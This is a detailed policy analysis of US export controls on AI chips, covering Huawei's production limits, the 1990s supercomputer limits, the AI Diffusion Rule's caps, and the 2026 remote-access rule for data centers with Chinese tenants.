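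If the United States limits the chips foreign buyers can get, they may turn to another supplier, most obviously China's Huawei. Critics of export limits warn that each refused sale will help Huawei grow. The size of this risk depends mostly on how many chips Huawei can make.

The estimates are low:

- IFP, in the figures Feith gave the Senate, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 1 to 2 percent of American production.
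- Epoch AI expects less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, and only around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.
- Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* has Huawei's share falling to 2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2027, even if Huawei makes four million chips that year.

Huawei's output grows in these forecasts, but its share falls because Nvidia's output grows faster. Huawei's main obstacle at present is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit next to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total of about 99 times as much computing. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

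SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China. It expects SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processors a year. The two forecasts can both be right if Chinese factories can make processors much faster than anyone can supply memory for them. In that case the memory figure matters more, because the processors are of little use without memory.

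No good public figure exists for Huawei's exports of AI chips, but its output limits how many it can export. Even at the top of IFP's range, a whole year's production would not fill one cluster of 200,000 GB300s, the largest size in the draft rule of March 2026. If Huawei exported a tenth of that production, its foreign buyers together would get about 16,000 B300-equivalents, slightly more than the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a single country. Chinese developers complain of shortages, so Huawei would have to turn away customers at home to export even that many.

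A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions on computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The claim is hard to reconcile with the amount of smuggling, and the executive has an obvious reason to make it.

### How good the Chinese chips are

The best evidence on Huawei's hardware at scale comes from its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. The estimate draws on satellite images, company disclosures, the efficiency of the chips and a model that infers power from the cooling equipment.

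These figures imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The estimate of 1.5 million for New Carlisle is probably too high, because Epoch treats Colossus 2 as the largest site by computing capacity, although New Carlisle uses more power. The figures also show that Horinger, with its Huawei chips, uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 at Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity and can tolerate this, but it would be a much bigger drawback for a customer in Singapore or Ireland, where power is scarce.

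Chinese chips do work, however. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips more broadly as running popular models and beginning to train new ones. Running a model on Ascend chips doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained it on them, and training is harder.

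The Chinese delivery company Meituan makes a bolder claim, that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. It is at least arithmetically possible. Anthropic's filing lists the Ascend 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about four-fifths of an H100. At 25 percent utilization, a low figure that allows for poor software, 50,000 chips of that speed could do 10^26 operations in about four months.

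A foreign buyer could do serious AI work on Chinese chips if it could get enough of them. For the next few years, the short supply of these chips protects the American position more than any lack of quality does. This helps the case for limits, but only as long as the forecasts about memory hold. Epoch expects Huawei's first chip with a new stacked design in 2030, and that design could make up for some of the company's disadvantage in manufacturing.

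### The case for selling widely

Supporters of wide export think the United States gains more from having foreign customers depend on its technology than from keeping the chips at home. Much of that dependence comes from software. Programmers use a set of tools called CUDA to write for Nvidia's chips, and moving that work to Huawei's Ascend chips takes time and money. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Bugs get fixed when many people use a product and report problems. If American limits pushed thousands of foreign programmers onto Huawei's chips, those programmers would help Huawei find its bugs. Hugging Face takes the possibility of a Chinese-centered AI industry seriously for similar reasons.

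Foreign sales also help pay for Nvidia's next chips. They give Washington leverage too, because customers need new chips every few years and the United States can refuse to supply them.

Feith partly agrees. He wants American chips, cloud services and models to dominate world markets, but he excludes China because he thinks selling chips there would help Chinese companies build better models and sell their own AI infrastructure to other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China could use some of that power in data centers abroad that compete with American ones, which is the competition that supporters of wide export fear.

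Feith is less convincing when he denies that export controls encourage Chinese companies to replace American products. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls. These examples show that China pursues self-sufficiency anyway, but controls could still speed it up, because a Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has a stronger reason to help Huawei fix its software.

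The leverage is also less secure than it sounds, because it works only if customers believe Washington might cut them off, and customers who believe that have a reason to look for another supplier. A president who threatens to stop a data center in Finland, a NATO ally, gives other governments the same reason, whether or not he follows through.

Selling chips widely and keeping the largest clusters in the United States are more compatible than either side tends to admit. A country's dependence on CUDA comes from how many of its programmers and companies use Nvidia's chips, so 50,000 chips spread among them create nearly as much dependence as 500,000 on one campus. A limit on only the largest sites would leave most of that dependence intact. Nvidia would lose some revenue, which grows with the number of chips sold, but as long as chips are scarce it can sell most of the affected chips to other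 buyers.

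## Fixed caps: supercomputers in the 1990s and the AI Diffusion Rule

A fixed cap is a numerical limit on the computing power that a country or company may receive in a given period. It is probably the simplest kind of limit to write down. BIS picks a number, adds up the chips it licenses, and refuses further licenses once the total reaches that number. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied such caps to AI chips in most of the world. The United States had already used numerical limits to restrict supercomputer exports in the 1990s. It had to raise those limits so often that by 2001 the president wanted to abolish them.

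### Four tiers of countries

Regulators measured supercomputer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Only a few such machines existed then, and American firms made nearly all of them. Japan was the other main source, and the American and Japanese governments had coordinated their sales since 1984.

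In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers:

- **Tier 1**, mainly Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, needed no licenses.
- **Tier 2**, which included South America, much of Southeast Asia and South Africa, needed them for computers above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3** had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000.
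- **Tier 4**, with countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

The tier 3 limit mattered most, but it didn't last. The table lists the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries, such as China and Russia, by announcement date.

| Announced | Limit without a license, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 (start of the tiers) | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
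| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The administration also dropped the separate military limit in August 2000.

Ordinary computers kept catching up with each new limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits many of them would have needed a license for export to China. A single product, Intel's Itanium chip, reportedly prompted the 2002 increase. A popular server with 32 Itaniums ran at about 190,000 MTOPS, which was the new limit. One H100 would reach nearly a billion MTOPS, about 5,000 times that limit, by a simple count of its 16-bit operations.

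### How ordinary machines undid the limits

The supercomputer limits applied to each machine, so unlike a true cap, they did not restrict how many machines a country could buy. A Chinese institute that could not get a 40,000 MTOPS computer could lawfully buy many small ones and connect them.

*Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, called the whole system "ineffective" for this reason. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president had just announced. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. Another Indian facility, which was on the US government's list of buyers suspected of links to weapons programs, was advertising its own cluster design. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs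 American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

However, clusters were harder to use than to build. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. A country that had to work this way lost time, even if its cluster had enough theoretical speed.

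Some evidence also suggests that the limits were worth having a few years earlier. The administration based its 1996 changes on a Stanford University study which concluded that nobody could control these computers any longer. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this. GAO testified the same month, also under the title *Export Controls*, that tier 3 countries apparently could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction. So the limits may have been a real obstacle in the mid-1990s and a weak one by 2000.

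Enforcement was poor throughout. Russia reportedly got 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the license requirement. After two years of negotiations, it agreed to move them to a new commercial computing center in the same town. Congress demanded inspections of computers already delivered to tier 3 countries, and in January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified to a backlog of about 700 inspections.

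No one found a good replacement for MTOPS. A Commerce advisory committee examined three other measures, and GAO judged that none would solve the clustering problem. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies wanted to drop MTOPS. Its defenders argued that an imperfect measure was better than none. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but he kept them because the law required it.

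### The Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule avoided the clustering mistake by counting the total processing performance (TPP) of all the advanced chips that BIS licensed for a country, whether the chips went into one building or a hundred. A buyer therefore gained nothing by splitting an order into small machines.

Buyers could still cluster uncontrolled chips, but doing so was far less attractive than in 2000. The worldwide license requirement began at 4,800 TPP per chip, so a buyer could in principle have matched a country's whole allocation with about 165,000 chips just below that threshold. BIS had partly blocked this by also controlling chips from 1,600 TPP upward if they had enough performance for their area. The remaining uncontrolled chips were weaker or bulkier and would have needed much more networking and power to do the same work.

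BIS divided the world into three groups:

- **Eighteen favored countries and the United States.** Ten were members of the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies with headquarters in these countries could generally receive chips there without a license and without a cap. They had to certify how they would use the chips, and exporters had to report to BIS once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.
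- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau.** BIS left the strict rules for China and the others as they were.
- **Everyone else.** This middle group included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the UAE. The caps were for these countries.

BIS gave two criteria for the favored list: a country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its firms had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its partners. The list included some members of the European Union, such as Spain, but not others, such as Portugal.

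A buyer in the middle group could get up to 26.9 million TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) each year without a license. This limit applied to each company that would own the chips. The seller had to ship to that company without using a distributor and obtain a certificate that the purchase would not take the buyer over its limit.

Larger orders needed a license and counted toward the country's allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its allocation, then refuse further applications. Each application had to include a purchase order, presumably so that nobody could reserve part of an allocation for chips they might never buy. BIS could as much as double the allocation of a country whose government gave the United States suitable security assurances.

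Every country in the group had the same allocation. Fifty thousand H100s would be one for every eight people in Iceland and one for roughly every 29,000 in India. BIS called these "default" allocations, so it evidently expected countries that wanted more to negotiate or use approved operators. But the default ignored population, industry and the risk of smuggling, so it is hard to justify as a measure of how many chips a country can safely have.

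The exception for small orders created a loophole in the caps. BIS planned to count only licensed chips against a country's allocation, so purchases under the exception apparently would not have counted. Thirty companies that each bought the yearly maximum would have received 807 million TPP, more than their country's three-year allocation. BIS would have known the companies' names because exporters had to send it the certificates, but all thirty could have rented their chips to the same customer.

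The rule would also have stopped counting chips toward the allocation once their owner lost, scrapped, resold or moved them elsewhere. This makes sense for a burnt-out server but, even more oddly, if smugglers took 10,000 H100s out of a country, the country would apparently have regained room for 10,000 more.

### Ceilings for approved operators

A company could get chips outside a country's cap by becoming a "validated end user", an operator that BIS had approved in advance, subject to conditions on security and ownership. Approval could be national, which was open to companies from the middle group, or global, which was only for companies from the favored countries and the United States.

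An approved national operator had a separate cap in each country where it operated. The cap started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose every quarter to 5,064 million in 2027, which is about 320,000 H100s. Each quarter's cap applied to the operator's total installed chips, including those installed in earlier quarters.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per owner per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 672 | 448 |
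| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 19,750 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation with a full increase | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 39,500 | 26,300 |
| Approved national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 15,800 | 10,600 |
| Approved national operator, late 2026 | 4,273 million | 269,900 | 106,800 | 71,200 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 | 126,600 | 84,400 |

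Approved operators' chips did not count toward the country allocation. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the example of a company whose licensed chips count toward the country's allocation until it becomes an approved national operator. It then has its own allocation and no longer draws on the country's. BIS also allowed several such operators in one country. Two could together have had 640,000 H100s there by 2027, almost 13 times the country allocation.

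The cap of 50,000 H100s applied only to buyers who had not obtained approval, and did not limit the total computing power a country could host. BIS said it wanted the allocations to encourage companies to qualify for approval, so the cap was partly a way to push buyers to accept American security conditions.

BIS gave approved global operators percentages instead of amounts. Such a company could build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, as long as it kept to these limits:

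- It could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favored countries and the United States.
- It could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.
- If it had American headquarters, it had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s could put up to 500,000 of them in middle-group countries, with no more than 140,000 in any one, so it would need to build in at least four such countries to use the full 500,000. It could put another 500,000 in places such as Finland or Japan, and it would have to keep the remaining million in the United States. If it put 140,000 in Malaysia, that would be nearly three times the country's allocation for all buyers without approval.

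A percentage cap lets larger companies build larger clusters. Under the same rule, a cloud company with 100,000 H100s could put only 7,000 of them in Malaysia. It would have to add chips at home or in the favored countries before it could build a large cluster in Malaysia.

### A company that wants 20,000 H100s

Take a Polish company that wanted to buy 20,000 H100s in early 2025 and had no approval as an operator. Their combined computing power is

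20,000 × 15,832 ≈ 317 million TPP,

which is 40 percent of Poland's allocation. The small-order exception would not have helped much, because at 1,700 chips a year the purchase would have taken almost 12 years.

The company would instead have applied for a license with its purchase order attached. If nobody else in Poland had received a license, BIS would have presumed approval, and the country would have had 473 million TPP left. A second company could then have bought another 20,000 H100s, leaving room for only about 9,900 more. A third company that wanted 20,000 would have been too late, even if its project was more useful or more secure.

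An agreement between the Polish and American governments could have doubled the allocation. The same order would then have been 20 percent of the total, and the third company could also have had its chips. The first company could instead have become an approved national operator. Its 20,000 H100s would then have used half of its own opening ceiling and none of Poland's allocation. It could also have rented chips from an approved American cloud company without using any of the allocation.

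Newer chips would have used up the allocation much faster. The 317 million TPP that covered 20,000 H100s would have covered only 7,900 GB200s or 5,300 GB300s. For 20,000 GB300s, the company would have needed 1.2 billion TPP, one and a half times the entire country's basic allocation.

This is reasonable for GB200s, but GB300s would have been a poor choice for training, because their extra TPP comes only from the 4-bit format. A country that used its whole allocation on GB300s would have had the 8-bit speed of about 33,000 H100s, a third less than if it had bought H100s or GB200s. A cap in TPP therefore affects which chips people buy as well as how many.

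### How fast the caps would have aged

The most obvious objection to a fixed cap is that it goes out of date. The country allocation was soon far below the size of the largest data centers.

The ceilings for approved national operators are a fairer test because BIS designed them to rise. BIS said they represented clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind what the most advanced models would require. The ceiling for the last quarter of 2026 was about 270,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest single site passed that level around May 2025, so an operator at its ceiling would have been about 18 months behind instead of 12. The ceiling for the end of 2027 was 320,000 H100s, which the largest site had reached by about July 2025, so an operator at that ceiling would be almost two and a half years behind.

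This comparison is rough because BIS was estimating the cluster needed for a training run, and a developer may not use a whole site for one run. Still, it is clear enough that AI clusters outgrew BIS's three-year forecast within two years.

A fixed cap that becomes too strict relative to the largest clusters leaves a country further behind the leaders, which may suit a government that wants to stay ahead. But the cap also becomes looser in another sense, because developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, 50,000 H100s could do after three years what took 400,000 at the start. That rate is only an assumption, but any steady improvement would let a country's developers build better models with the same number of chips.

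Defenders of fixed caps usually reply that officials can change the number. BIS set no allocations for the years after 2027 and promised to review the allocations annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. The government did repeatedly revise the supercomputer limits. GAO counted five revisions between 1993 and August 2000, and two more followed by January 2002.

Those revisions were also poorly justified. From 1998 the president had to send Congress a report justifying each change for tier 3 countries and assessing its effect on national security. GAO found the two reports from 2000 inadequate. They discussed whether other countries could get individual computers of the new speed but ignored clusters, and they covered only some of the military uses. The administration changed the limits to follow the market and made the security argument afterward. Officials who reviewed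 AI caps every year would face the same pressure from companies with new chips to sell.

The percentages for approved global operators avoid much of this. When an American company doubles its computing power, the amount it may put in Malaysia also doubles, without a change to the regulation. BIS would have needed a reliable figure for each company's total, but a handful of large companies own most AI chips and could presumably have supplied one. A percentage of existing computing power would be meaningless for a Polish firm that owns no chips. BIS could have set country allocations as a share of the largest clusters or of world sales, but buyers would have lost the certainty that attracted them to fixed numbers.

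### Training one model at several sites

The supercomputer limits applied to single machines, so linking machines into clusters defeated them. Some critics expect training across distant sites to defeat limits on AI clusters in the same way.

The difficulty for developers is the data that the sites have to exchange. Suppose two sites with 25,000 H100s each train a model with a trillion weights, and each correction to the weights uses 50 million tokens, or word fragments. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. At 40 percent of the chips' top 16-bit speed, the calculation for one correction takes

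6 × 10^12 × 50 × 10^6 ÷ (50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 15 seconds.

The sites then have to exchange two terabytes of proposed changes to the weights, at two bytes each. That takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, so the chips would be working only 9 percent of the time.

The sites can exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site makes hundreds of corrections on its own before the sites combine their results. If the two sites in the example exchanged data after every 100 corrections, they would work for 1,500 seconds and exchange data for 160, so the chips would be busy about 90 percent of the time. Compressing the data to a quarter of its size would raise that to 97 percent. But the sites' versions of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

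Developers have already trained models across multiple sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. In May 2025 the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights whose final training ran on computers around the world. In 2026 the team behind Covenant-72B trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. That comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a developer could spread a far larger 10-gigawatt run over about two dozen sites linked by a dedicated network, without much extra time or money.

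A rich company with good fiber connections can train a very large model across several sites, which undermines a limit on the size of any single site. Groups that rely on the public internet are still far behind.

Splitting a cluster across sites does much less to weaken a cap on a country's total. Five Polish sites with 10,000 H100s each would have used up the same allocation as one site with 50,000. To gain anything, a developer would have had to combine the allocations of several countries. It could have had 250,000 H100s by using 50,000 in each of five countries, but only if everyone else in those countries went without. BIS would have noticed five license applications from the same buyer, but it would have had more trouble spotting five local owners who all rented their chips to one developer, and each owner's application would have had a presumption of approval.

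The weakness of a country cap is that customers can rent computing power in other countries. For this reason, under its November 2026 rule, BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers, but only when the customers come from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

### Running models on scattered chips

Running a finished model does not require a large cluster. The 1,700 H100s that any middle-group company could buy in a year without a license have enough memory to hold 68 copies of a trillion-weight model. If the danger comes from how people use models, critics can argue that caps designed around training do not address it.

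The criticism applies more to site limits than to country caps. A country's total number of chips is a good measure of how many copies of a model it can run, wherever the chips are. An allocation of 50,000 H100s would have limited the number of copies almost as well as it limited training, except for chips that came in through small orders and approved operators.

This makes the caps too broad for their stated purpose. BIS said they were needed to ensure that clusters capable of training the most advanced models stayed in low-risk places. A country might have wanted 60,000 H100s for its hospitals and tax offices, spread across 60 sites with slow connections between them. It could hardly have used them to train such a model, but BIS would still have refused the last 10,000 unless the country had an agreement or the buyer had approval.

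BIS placed no new restrictions on using American models through apps or APIs, which let one company's software send requests to another company's model. A Polish hospital, for example, could have sent its questions to a model running in Virginia or Ireland. This access would have met much of the demand for AI services, but not many governments' demand for computing located in their own countries and under local control. It also would have strengthened the American cloud companies that ran the models.

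The caps would probably have slowed unapproved companies trying to build very large clusters in the middle group of countries. But they would have been a poor way to identify dangerous uses, and they would have needed constant revision. The percentage limits for global operators and the separate ceilings for approved companies were better designed than the 790 million TPP cap, which got most of the attention.

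### Eighteen months without enforcement

No one ever had to comply with the caps. BIS had given exporters until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, after protests from industry and foreign governments, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. The department called the Biden administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it would issue a replacement.

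The Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. The department wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version of the same press release it wrote "initiated".

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the department should have submitted the decision to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to both houses before the rules take effect, and gives Congress a period in which to reject them by a special procedure. The department replied that it had only announced the start of a process. GAO agreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final, applied to everyone, and was itself a rule that the department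 had to submit. GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

GAO issued its decision on May 12, 2026, a year after the announcement, but the decision did not restore the caps. The regulations formally remained in effect, but BIS did not enforce them. This affected more than the caps, because the Diffusion Rule had also rewritten older provisions that BIS still wanted companies to obey, including the license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

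The formal repeal took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS put it in the same rule as the new controls on remote access and did not mention it in the announcement. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions and the controls on model weights. BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and an exception for companies that receive AI chips to develop, manufacture or store them. Those shipments had never counted toward the country caps because BIS did not want to disrupt the supply chain.

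The Polish company would generally not need a license for its 20,000 H100s now, as long as it had no Chinese parent company and did not plan to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. A Malaysian company with the same order would need a license, but BIS would no longer count the chips against a national total.

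## Licenses that depend on size and customer: the measures of 2026

In 2026 the Commerce Department tried two alternatives to fixed caps. In March it drafted a rule whose conditions became stricter as a cluster grew, then withdrew it. The requirements of the rule it adopted in November depend mainly on who uses a cluster.

### The draft of March 2026

The department never published its draft, so press reports are the only source for its contents. They described three levels, measured in Nvidia GB300s. The prices in the table assume about $45,000 per chip, the customs value of the GB300s that Megaspeed imported.

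| Size of cluster | Conditions | Computing power at the top of the level | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Simple review | 60 million TPP, or 3,800 H100s | $45 million |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Preclearance and possible inspections | 12 billion TPP, or 758,000 H100s | $9 billion |
| Above 200,000 for one company in one country | Terms between the two governments, with matching investment in American AI | No upper limit | No upper limit |

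This design makes practical sense because BIS has few inspectors abroad. It could have dealt with small buyers quickly and spent its time on the sites that might train a frontier model. A thousand GB300s would need about three years for a training run of 10^26 operations (in 16-bit numbers, at 40 percent of top speed), while two hundred thousand would need six days.

A threshold for closer review also does less damage than a cap when it goes out of date. By late 2026 the largest American site already had well over the computing power of 200,000 GB300s. A cap at that level would force BIS to refuse ordinary orders, while a review threshold would put too many buyers through an unnecessary procedure, but they would still have a way to get their chips.

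The middle level, though, would have put a university with 1,200 chips in the same category as a campus with 190,000. BIS could presumably have inspected only the campus, but the university would not have known that when it planned its budget.

The top level looks easy to avoid. A company that wanted 300,000 GB300s could have put 150,000 in Malaysia and 150,000 in Thailand, or brought in a partner to own half of them. With a good enough network between the sites, it could still have trained one model on all of them.

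Matching investment is the hardest condition to justify on security grounds, because money spent on a data center in Texas does not make one in Johor harder to steal from. The investment might give the host government something to lose if it misbehaved, and it would certainly help keep clusters in the United States, which is what Anthropic wanted from the Diffusion Rule. But that would make the condition industrial policy, and a rich country with weak security could meet it more easily than a poor country with good security.

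The department withdrew the draft on March 13 for reasons that remain unclear. The most likely reason is that the draft looked too much like the Diffusion Rule, which the department had condemned ten months earlier. Requiring friendly governments to negotiate over their largest data centers would have restarted the same argument.

Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a "cut-down" version of the Diffusion Rule that officials might share with industry as soon as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported only in November, citing two people familiar with the process, that the department was finishing it.

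### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers

By declining to enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS had let sellers argue that they no longer needed licenses for Chinese-owned buyers abroad. BIS rejected that argument a year later, in its guidance of May 2026.

The guidance could only restate existing law, so it did not restrict renting. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor needed a license to buy even one GB300, but it could rent 10,000 of them from a Malaysian company without a license.

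### How the November rule reaches a rental

BIS released the new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS had maintained since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, which made it legally difficult to regulate such rentals directly. The rule instead regulates the chips that make them possible.

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips are for a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Two hundred GB300s or 300 GB200s come to exactly 12 million TPP, so a data center can rent up to that many to such companies without triggering the license requirement.

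Because the requirement attaches to the data center, it may affect far more than the rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the controlled items as those "destined for use in data centers" that provide this much computing power to such companies. Read literally, that includes every AI chip going into the building. If a site rents 350 GB200s to a Chinese company and then orders 5,000 more for a Japanese bank, the supplier would apparently need a license for the bank's chips too. This is a strong reason for operators to consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate, as Morrison Foerster suggests, though it isn't clear how separate it has to be.

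The seller's knowledge at the time of the transaction is what counts. American export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out, so a distributor can't protect itself by never asking who the tenants are. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate whether anyone in the countries concerned owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The license requirement is narrower because it depends on headquarters. If Chinese investors own 60 percent of a customer that has its headquarters and ultimate parent in Singapore, the operator has to find this out but may not need a license.

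**Changes of use.** If a Chinese tenant arrives only after the chips were sold in good faith, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the license, not the original seller.

**Foreign-made servers.** Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with little American content if they know, at any point in the supply chain, that the chips are for a prohibited use. So a Japanese company that puts controlled American chips into its own servers must still consider where the servers will go.

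**Recommendation systems.** BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network, because it considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. ByteDance does both kinds of work. An operator that relies on the exemption needs a way to know what its tenant is running, and a tenant with trade secrets may not want to reveal that.

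BIS reviews applications case by case. This gives a Chinese company several quite different ways to get computing power:

| What the Chinese company does | License needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buys H200s for a site in China | Yes | Case by case, with conditions |
| Buys AI chips for its own site in Japan | Yes, from the first chip | Presumption of denial |
| Rents up to 12 million TPP at a Japanese company's site | Not under the new control | None |
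| Rents more than 12 million TPP there | Yes, apart from recommendation systems | Case by case |
| Uses a data center in the United States from abroad | Generally no | None |

In its announcement, BIS presented the rule as "further aligning" the controls on remote access with those on physical shipments, but the two are still far from aligned. A Chinese company has a better chance of renting 1,000 chips in Japan than of owning ten there. One defense of this difference is that a provider can cut off a customer's remote access, but BIS did not make that argument in the announcement.

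### A site in Japan with Chinese tenants

Suppose a Japanese company owns a data center in Tokyo with several thousand GB200s, each with 40,000 TPP. BIS doesn't require a license for Japan, so the company bought the chips without one. Its new customer is a software firm in Osaka whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The firm wants to train language models, so the exemption for recommendation systems doesn't apply.

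| Rental | Computing power | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 250 GB200s to the firm | 250 × 40,000 = 10 million TPP | No |
| 350 GB200s to the firm | 350 × 40,000 = 14 million TPP | Yes |
| 200 GB200s each to the firm and an unrelated Chinese-owned firm | 8 million each, 16 million together | Unclear, but safer to assume yes |

If the firm starts with 250 chips and later asks for another 100, the Japanese company needs a license before it agrees, because the site would then cross the threshold. The same applies if the extra 100 are at a second site in Kyoto and the two sites are "linked data centers" that share work over a network. If the sites aren't linked, the Tokyo site stays at 10 million TPP and the Kyoto site at 4 million, and neither needs a license.

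The case with two firms depends on a small difference in wording. In one passage of the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power provided to "an entity" with its headquarters or parent in one of the listed places. In the summary and in its discussion of changes of use, it refers to "companies". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses "an entity", while Morrison Foerster uses "companies".

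If the threshold applies to each customer, both firms are below it and the site needs no license. This reading has some merit, since two competitors with 200 chips each can't train a model that needs 400 unless they cooperate. But it would make the rule easy to exploit. Twenty Chinese tenants could each rent 300 GB200s in a single building, for a total of 240 million TPP, and some of them might be fronts for the same developer.

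If the threshold applies to all such customers together, the site is at 16 million TPP and needs a license. This reading fits the word "aggregate" in the threshold better, although BIS could have meant only that chips are added up. The Japanese company would be unwise to rely on the first reading without asking BIS.

Other questions would come up as soon as the company drafted a contract:

- The firm might reserve 350 chips but normally use 250. BIS writes of providing "access", which suggests that the reservation counts.
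- The Japanese company might run an AI model itself and sell only the answers to Chinese customers. It is hard to say whether that provides them with computing power or merely with a service that uses some.

BIS could answer these questions in guidance or in a revised rule. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as subjects for companies to comment on.

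### Tenants who were already there

A data center that was already above the threshold when BIS published the rule has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it continues the service after that without a license, it will "face future export restrictions". A data center that crossed the threshold on November 25 gets no such period.

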